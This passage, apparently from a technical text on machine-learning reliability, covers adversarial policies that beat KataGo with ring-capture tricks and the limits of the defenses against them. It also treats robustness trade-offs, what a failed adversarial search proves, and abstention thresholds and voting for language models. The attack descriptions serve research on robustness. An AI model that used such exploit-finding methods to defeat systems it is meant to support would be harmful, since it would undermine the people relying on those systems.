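The filter's weaknesses might reflect only a small model's limited ability, but Go programs allow a test on far more capable systems. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, so it mostly trains on positions that arise between players like itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network while planning but could only make legal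 moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, and a hand-written rule stopped this attack completely. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

The second adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaw before. After they found it, a human expert learned the strategy from game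 records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including a small share of training games that started from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched 32 steps per move. After further training against that version, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

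Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defenses. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the way convolutional networks build up a picture of the board from small patches. A newly trained adversary beat every defense in a large share of games:

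| Defense | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this work, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round program, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

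Most of the successful attacks used another version of the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings, but not rings in general. One entirely new attack induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these exploits among the known imperfections of Go programs.

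### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training doesn't always make a model worse on ordinary inputs. The injury filter wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences before adversarial training and 24.5% after. Image classifiers, however, usually become much worse on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The last column below includes only robust models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

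| Dataset and allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The average loss is 8 to 29 points compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, but that figure partly reflects differences in architecture and training data. The matched comparison isn't exact either, because some robust models used extra data, which would make the loss look smaller.

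Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Ordinary models get nearly every attacked image wrong. In the first row, a robust model loses about 8 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains about 53 on attacked ones, so its average accuracy is higher when attackers alter more than about one image in eight.

### Uneven robustness

Adversarial training also harms some classes more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

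| Class | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

All classes have the same number of images, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the disparity between classes. With ordinary training, the error on attacked images was 100% in every class. Adversarial training lowered it in every class, but by very different amounts, so the results became less equal even though every class improved. It also raised the error on unaltered images in every class and widened the gap between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

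Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, one narrower than the other. For example, suppose each input is a single number. The easy class is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The model picks a cutoff and assigns everything below it to the easy class. An attacker can move any input by 1 in either direction.

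| Error | Cutoff with the lowest ordinary error (−0.34) | Cutoff with the lowest error under attack (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, unaltered | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Hard class, unaltered | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easy class, attacked | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Hard class, attacked | 25.1% | 35.2% |

An attack effectively moves the two classes closer together. Many inputs of the easy class, which is narrower, then lie near the old cutoff, while those of the hard class are more spread out. Moving the cutoff toward the hard class therefore corrects more errors on easy inputs than it adds on hard ones. This lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it raises the hard class's error with or without an attack.

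Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that average robustness can give false reassurance, because an attacker can target the weakest class.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) suggests that the problem persists across training methods. It evaluated 22 robust models without attacking them, using a score based on how far a model's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the next most likely one. The score gives a lower bound on how large a change to the input must be to alter the answer. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and models with higher average scores tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. But that gap is an absolute difference, so it can grow even when the worst class improves.

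Researchers have tried to directly improve robustness on the weakest class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) combines adversarial training with DRO by reweighting the classes, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty based on which classes the model confuses under attack. Both report improvements, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that giving more weight to an underrepresented group can make that group easier to attack, because its examples may end up closer to the boundary where the model's answer changes.

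### Whether more data and compute help

Robust models still lose some accuracy, though larger models and datasets have reduced the loss. Bunzel finds that the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary models has narrowed over the years. The gap still averages about 6 points for the ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 and 13 points for the ten most robust on ImageNet. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

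Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%, using 300 million synthetic training images. They also fitted a formula for how the loss falls with the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Neither a larger model nor more data reduces E, so the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. The researchers estimate from a small study that people also score about 90% on such images, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels. Much of the remaining 10% error therefore comes from flaws in the test. But reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips.

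*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models and finds that ten times as much training data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, while a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. Data quality and the training objective mattered more than scale alone. The percentages are averages over all images, so they don't show whether scale narrows the gap between classes.

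### What a failed search can establish

An adversarial search that finds no failures does not put an upper bound on the failure rate, as a random sample would, because the searchers did not choose their inputs at random. It can put a bound on how easily similar searchers will find a failure. If contractors find nothing in 300 hours and their chance of success is the same every hour, they would probably find fewer than one failure per 100 hours on average. Another team with better tools might still find one in minutes.

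A search that finds no failures is more reassuring the more likely it was to find one if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious failure remains. A search that finds nothing lowers this to 9% if it had a 90% chance of detecting such a failure, but only to 41% if it had a 30% chance. The developer can estimate the chance of detection by planting known failures and counting how many the searchers find, but this gives little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

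A failed search for weaknesses can make a model look more robust than it is, as happened in the nine-round Go defense. Three of the intermediate versions held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary then beat all three, even when those versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that the three versions were no more robust than the last version.

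A search can also be designed to estimate a failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues suggest adapting a method that samples increasingly risky inputs in stages. If 10% of ordinary inputs reach a certain level of risk, 10% of those reach the next level, and so on for six levels, the last level contains one input in a million. Testing a few thousand inputs at each level takes far less work than drawing millions at random. But the method requires a measure of risk that rises before the model fails. The Go program KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often didn't fall until one move before it lost its stones.

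## Handling hard inputs by abstaining or computing more

All the methods so far change the model before deployment, and all of them leave some errors. During use, a system can deal with those errors by declining to answer inputs it will probably get wrong or by using more computation on them.

### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, the system computes a confidence score for each answer and abstains if the score is below a threshold. A simple score is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. For language models, developers also use the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right.

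Suppose that a model attempts 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Model's confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 |
| 70% to 95% | 300 | 45 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 50 |

Without a threshold, coverage (the share of inputs that the system answers) is 100%, and selective risk (the error rate among those answers) is 10.7%. A threshold of 70% lowers coverage to 90% and risk to 6.3%. A threshold of 95% lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 2%. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold.

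Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) can each mislead on their own. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. To tell which model abstains better, we have to compare their risks at the same coverage.

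### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with an abstention. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the model's chance of being wrong on input x is e(x), then answering costs e(x) on average and abstaining costs d. Abstaining is cheaper whenever

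e(x) > d

Under Chow's rule, if an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is at most 10%.

The rule minimizes average loss, but it also limits the chance of error on each answered input. If the probabilities e(x) are correct, that chance is never above d. Because the limit applies to each answered input separately, it holds in every region, however one draws the regions. The system still refuses more often in some regions than in others.

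Model A from the earlier comparison gets 1% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones wrong. Suppose half of the hard inputs have a 10% chance of error and the other half have a 50% chance.

| Cost of abstaining, d | Coverage of easy inputs | Coverage of hard inputs | Error among answered hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | No answers |

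With d = 0.2, the system makes 14 errors per 1,000 inputs and abstains 50 times, for a total loss of 24. Answering everything would give a loss of 39, and refusing all the hard inputs would give 29. People with hard inputs get far fewer wrong answers than before, but half the time they get no answer.

The limit is only as reliable as the probabilities. A model can be calibrated, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and still exceed the limit on some inputs. Suppose that it reports 90% on a set of inputs, half of which it always gets right and half of which it gets right 80% of the time. It is calibrated because it averages 90% across the set. With d = 0.1, the system answers all of these inputs, but half of them have a 20% chance of error. Knowing the true probability at each input would require assumptions about the data, for the same reason that no useful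 prediction set can guarantee its error rate at every input.

### Setting a threshold from data

A developer can instead limit the average error among the answers the system gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this with a set of labeled questions that the model has not trained on:

1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds in advance.
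2. For each threshold, count the answers that would pass and how many of those are wrong.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, allowing a chance of δ/K that the bound is too low.
4. Choose the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the error limit. If no threshold qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

Dividing δ by K accounts for the possibility that one of many thresholds may look safe by luck. The simpler of the paper's two bounds adds √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers that pass. With 100 thresholds, δ = 5% and 1,000 passing answers, this margin is 6.2 points, so a limit of 10% requires an observed error rate of at most 3.8%. With 100 passing answers, the margin is 19.5 points, so even zero observed errors would not meet the limit. The other bound, the Clopper-Pearson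 bound, is exact for counts of right and wrong answers, and 73 correct answers with no wrong ones are enough to meet the same limit.

The proof requires fixing the thresholds in advance and dividing by K. The algorithm printed in the paper takes its thresholds from the labeled data and leaves out the division, so the theorem doesn't fully cover it. The labeled questions must also resemble the ones users ask. The guarantee covers only the average over all answers, not each region.

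### When abstaining widens the gap

Jones and colleagues tested how abstaining affects separate groups. They trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets known to contain shortcuts, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five.

The effect on the worst group's accuracy varied by dataset. On MultiNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised it from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On the other text dataset, Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as coverage was lowered. On CelebA, lowering coverage reduced the worst group's accuracy. The model was more likely to be wrong about photographs in that group when it was more confident.

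Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when the answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero, on both sides. Suppose that the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1:

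| Center of the group's margins | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy with the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

In the last group, confident wrong answers outnumber confident right ones, so removing the uncertain answers lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and a wider class of symmetric distributions, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below 50%, as it did for the worst group in CelebA.

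Even above 50% accuracy, abstaining can help the worst group less than it should. Jones and colleagues compared real systems with a benchmark that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. For example, if a system withholds half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, the benchmark raises a group's accuracy from 60% to 73%. The real systems did substantially worse than the benchmark on the worst groups, because their confidence scores were least informative for those groups.

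In the X-ray dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. If the model abstained on these patients instead of giving a confident wrong answer, their images would go to a doctor.

Models trained with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, largely avoided the problem. Their accuracy was similar across groups before any abstaining, and the worst group's accuracy then rose steadily as coverage fell, at about the rate of the benchmark, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Abstaining therefore works best when combined with training for the worst group, because it can widen the gap between groups if the model's errors are already very unequal.

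### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A developer who knows the groups can also give each one its own threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small language models and an error limit of 10%. Their main test was ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They randomly split the questions in half 500 times, setting thresholds on one half and testing on the other.

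In one experiment, the first half of the questions was split equally among easy, medium and hard, but 50% of the questions in the second half, used for testing, were hard. The table shows how often the error rate among answered questions exceeded 10%. Difficulty is the tested model's lack of confidence in the first pair of columns and comes from a different model in the second pair.

| Model | One threshold (own difficulty) | Threshold per level (own difficulty) | One threshold (other model's difficulty) | Threshold per level (other model's difficulty) |
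|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

A single threshold is a compromise between groups, so it fails when the mix of questions shifts toward the group it suits least. Over all answered questions, the overshoot was usually modest, since Qwen's error with one threshold averaged 9.9%. Within the worst difficulty level, however, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and whether the mix had shifted.

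Salem and colleagues also tested a more cautious method on questions whose mix did not change. It first tries the threshold for the question's topic and difficulty, then the thresholds for broader groups. It divides the 5% risk of a wrong guarantee among all the groups. ARC Challenge has only one topic, so only difficulty mattered.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Error, one threshold | Error, group thresholds |
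|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

With group thresholds, Qwen and Llama never exceeded the 10% error limit in 500 trials, whereas with a single threshold they exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials, respectively. Group thresholds also reduced coverage by 37 points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. The error rate fell to about 2%, far below the limit, so the models refused many questions they could have answered.

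Most of the group method's improvement came from answering fewer inputs. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it had the same coverage as the group method, it protected the worst difficulty level about as well in five of six comparisons. The group method still has a practical advantage because it finds a safe coverage automatically. For the single threshold, Salem and colleagues had to take that coverage from the group method's results.

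On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of questions wrong. With a 10% error limit, they abstained on every question. Llama answered some questions but still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points in its worst group. A weaker model therefore abstains on more questions, and a weak enough one abstains on all of them.

Thresholds can also stop working when something else about the system changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt and got an error rate of 7.3%. When they kept the threshold but asked the model to reason step by step, the error rate rose to 20.3%. A new threshold reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Mistakes in the labeled data can instead make a threshold too strict. With 5% of the labels wrong, a single threshold covered 57% of questions instead of 85%, because the model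 appeared less accurate than it was.

### Why recalibration rarely helps

When confidence scores don't match accuracy, a common remedy is to recalibrate them, for instance by turning every reported 95% into 80%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows why this does little for selective prediction. If the same recalibration turns 99% into 90%, answers reported at 99% still rank above those reported at 95%. At any given coverage, the system therefore accepts the same answers as before and makes the same errors.

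Recalibration can still help set the threshold, because Chow's rule compares a probability with the penalty for abstaining and so needs calibrated scores. But the threshold only selects a point on the risk-coverage curve, and recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the curve.

To measure how much a better order could help, Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an ideal system that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy is a, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage c is

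- 100% if c ≤ a
- a/c if c > a

If a model with 80% accuracy abstained on its wrong answers first, its accuracy would be 100% at any coverage up to 80%, and 88.9% at 90% coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms: irreducible error, the limits of the type of model, wrong ordering of inputs, chance variation in a finite test, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the inputs.

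Better ordering cannot remove the first of these. If 70% of patients with identical records survive, nothing in the records shows which predictions of survival will be wrong. At 50% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100%, but any real system would get 70%, and the whole 30-point gap is irreducible.

In experiments on small photographs with 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, the most widely used form of recalibration, made confidence match accuracy better but barely changed the gap. With many classes, it can still have a small effect by slightly reordering answers. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed which answers came first. The gap grew when the researchers degraded the images and on tissue images from a different hospital, so confidence scores were least useful when the inputs had changed.

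Recalibrating each group separately, by contrast, can change the order between groups. If 90% confidence means 90% accuracy on easy questions but 70% on hard ones, separate recalibration moves the hard questions down the ranking. Applying one threshold afterward has the same effect as applying separate thresholds to the original scores. Separate recalibration can help only if the groups add information that the score lacks. Salem and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which adds none. That may be why a single threshold did equally well at the same coverage.

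### How often current models guess

A language model can also abstain by itself, by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partly correct answers.

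In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%, calculated from two other published scores. It answered 68% of questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and declined or was partly right on the other 10%.

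By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Carbon had about 63% coverage and 7% selective risk, while Fable 5.1 had about 90% coverage and 24% selective risk. For every 100 questions, Fable answered 9 more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more wrongly. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures don't show which model is better at recognizing its own errors, because their coverage differs.

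Models have changed quickly in this respect. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when the benchmark launched in November 2025. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The firm has removed questions that had become too easy since the launch, so comparisons with the later figures are approximate. A model with a low hallucination rate on obscure facts may still fail to recognize its errors elsewhere, and models rarely declined the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

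Developers can train a model to abstain by changing how they score it. One method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer when p is above one half. This is Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining. But each trained model answers a fixed share of inputs, and Zhang and colleagues found that retraining with different rewards for abstaining barely changed that share.

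TruthRL was compared with a confidence threshold applied to the model it started from, using three language models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL made fewer errors at the same coverage, mainly because training had also improved its answers. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. A threshold on a strong confidence score did just as well (84.6%), but a threshold on the model's raw probabilities reached only 59.5%.

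Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterward. At matched coverage, the average selective risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods. The approach did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, but it lets a developer change the coverage without retraining. The comparison covers only average risk, so the lesson from Jones and colleagues about the worst group still applies.

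### Voting

Instead of refusing a hard input, a system can make several attempts and return the most common answer. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p on each attempt, independently. The majority of 11 attempts is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. A success rate of 60% becomes about 75%, and one of 40% becomes about 25%. Voting therefore increases the gap between these two questions from 20 points to about 51. It strengthens whatever answer the model already favors.

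For this reason, voting can lower accuracy even in a region where most attempts succeed. Suppose the success rate is 90% on half of a region's questions and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. After voting, the rates are nearly 100% and about 8%, so the average falls to 54%.

The result changes when a question has many possible wrong answers. If no two wrong attempts ever agree, the right answer wins the vote once it appears twice. Eleven attempts then raise a 60% success rate to 99.9% and a 40% success rate to 97%, so the gap nearly disappears. Real models fall between the two cases. Voting may help on some hard problems, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent where models reasoned for longer. It can't help on questions that a model fails in the same way every time.

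### Checked attempts

If a program can check answers, one correct attempt is enough. Mathematical proofs in a formal language and code with thorough tests come close to this ideal. With a perfect checker, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 99% chance of success requires

k ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

A 99% chance of at least one success takes 2 independent attempts if each succeeds 90% of the time, and 21 if each succeeds 20% of the time. Any two questions with success rates above zero can therefore reach the same reliability, but the harder one needs more attempts. If every attempt fails, the system can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

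An imperfect checker brings the inequality back. Suppose that it passes every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and that the system keeps trying until an answer passes. The answer it returns is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for 99% success, perfect checker | Returned answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | Largest f that gives 99% |
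|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 99.4% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 21 | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 459 | 16.8% | 0.01% |

On hard questions, the model produces many more wrong answers for each right one, so a larger share of the answers that pass the checker are wrong. Getting the same reliability at a 20% success rate as at 90% requires a checker that passes wrong answers at about one thirty-sixth the rate. This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If the checker always passes a particular wrong answer, reliability will be lower than calculated when the model produces that answer often enough.

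### Handing hard questions to a stronger model

A system can also send a hard question to a more capable model, which requires recognizing that the question is hard before answering it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that language models tend to overestimate what they can solve. They trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between attempting a question and handing it over.

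The correct choice depends on what counts as being able to solve a question. Yang and colleagues required at least one right answer in five attempts for mathematics and at least three for multiple-choice science. A question with a 30% success rate meets the first standard 83% of the time and the second only 16% of the time. The first standard suits a system that can check its answers. Without a checker, a model that attempts every question that meets this standard will often be wrong.

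Reinforcement learning worked best. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and both decisions count equally. The trained model did slightly better than judging by the agreement among five complete answers, which scored 0.78, and it didn't have to solve the problem first. On science questions, the trained model scored only 0.64.

Training on examples of the correct decision was less successful. When the examples contained only the decision, the models kept on average a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science. When Yang and colleagues added explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B correctly chose whether to attempt 79.0% of mathematics questions. But it could solve 81.8% of them, so attempting every question would have been the correct choice more often.

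### Self-correction

A program that is right on most inputs can sometimes be used to get reliable answers on every input, without a checker. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, called self-correction, around 1990. It works for functions whose value at any input can be computed from their values at other, randomly chosen inputs.

Take multiplication by 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. This function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, with all arithmetic done on remainders. Suppose that a program P computes it but is wrong on a share ε of the 101 possible inputs, perhaps always the same ones. To find f(x):

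1. Pick r at random from 0 to 100.
2. Run the program on x + r and on r.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.
4. Repeat with new values of r and take the most common result.

Suppose that P always fails at x = 13. With r = 40, the procedure finds f(13) without running P on 13. It runs P on 53 and 40 instead, which gives f(53) = 68 and f(40) = 78. The difference is −10, which equals 91 modulo 101, and this is the correct value of 7 × 13.

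For any x, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so each run of P fails with probability at most ε, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 2ε. If ε is 5%, the error rate is at most 10% for every input, including those on which P always fails. A majority vote over 11 choices of r lowers this bound to about 0.03%. Voting helps on every input here because the random choice of r already gives each one a success rate well above 50%.

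The idea extends to polynomials over a finite number system. A polynomial of degree d is determined on a line by its values at d + 1 points, so a procedure can recover the value at any input from the program's outputs at d + 1 other points on a random line through that input. The chance of failure before voting is at most (d + 1)ε, so the program has to be more accurate to begin with.

Self-correction therefore needs an exact rule for computing the answer to any input from the answers to random inputs. It also needs a program with a low error rate on inputs drawn uniformly at random, not just on the inputs users usually send. Most tasks for language models have no such rule. For example, nobody can work out what is in a photograph from correct descriptions of randomly chosen photographs, or diagnose a patient from the diagnoses of other patients chosen at random.

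Rewording a question is a weaker substitute. A reworded version stays close to the original instead of being drawn from all possible questions, so the model may fail on every version. But some failures depend on details that rewording could change, since models often failed only one of the four related questions in a *Humanity's First Exam* family. If the versions are equivalent, a vote across them could correct such a failure, while repeating the failed version would not.

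## Counting what equal performance costs

Lowering error in a hard region usually costs something elsewhere, such as more errors on easy inputs, more refusals or more work for the developer. To see whether the change is worthwhile, a developer can audit the system before and after it:

1. Run the old and new models on the same fresh questions from every region.
2. In each region, count the old errors that the new model fixes and the new errors that it makes.
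3. Scale these counts by each region's share of real inputs.
4. Divide the net errors added elsewhere by the net errors removed from the hard region.

Step 4 gives an exchange rate. The separate counts in step 2 matter even when they cancel out, because users may have learned where the old model fails.

### An exchange rate for CelebA

Published accuracies are often enough for steps 3 and 4. In Sagawa and colleagues' hair-color experiment, blond men made up about 85 in 10,000 training images. If the test data have the same share, replacing the fully trained average-case model with early-stopped group DRO has these effects per 10,000 photographs:

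| | Average-case errors | Group DRO errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (85) | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Everyone else (9,915) | 470 | 810 | +340 |
| Total | 520 | 820 | +300 |

Group DRO adds 8 to 9 errors for each one it removes, though the change in error rates looks much better. The error rate falls by 47 percentage points for blond men and rises by only about 3 points for everyone else, but there are 116 other photographs for each one of a blond man.

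The calculation assumes that blond men are still the worst group after the change. If they aren't, their error is below 12% and the exchange rate is slightly better, but even with no errors left in that group it would be about 7. The choice of models to compare also matters:

| Average-case model and group DRO model | Errors removed from worst group | Errors added elsewhere | Added per error removed |
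|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained; stopped early | 40 | 340 | 8.5 |
| Both stopped early | 54 | 334 | 6.2 |
| Both with a strong penalty on large parameters | 42 | 272 | 6.5 |
| Both after a wider search over settings | 35 | 235 | 6.7 |

The group DRO model from the wider search makes about 110 fewer errors outside the worst group than the early-stopped one, and no more within it. About a third of the 340 added errors were therefore avoidable. Group DRO also gains less over a better average-case model. The one that Idrissi and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy would make only about 17 errors on blond men, 6 more than their group DRO model.

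If all errors are equally harmful and the mix of photographs stays the same, none of these exchanges is worthwhile. The first exchange becomes worthwhile if an error on a blond man does at least 8.5 times as much harm as another error, which is hard to believe when the task is classifying hair color. That exchange would also reduce total errors if blond men made up more than about 7% of the photographs, eight times their share in the data. A developer who had promised an error rate of at most 12% in every group would need group DRO.

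The case would be stronger for medical images if the worst group were patients who had not yet been treated, because missing one of them may well be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Human review might be cheaper than either model, but only if someone can recognize the group in advance. Nobody can send just the blond men to a reviewer without first knowing who is blond, which is what the model is meant to determine.

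### Gains that come from chance

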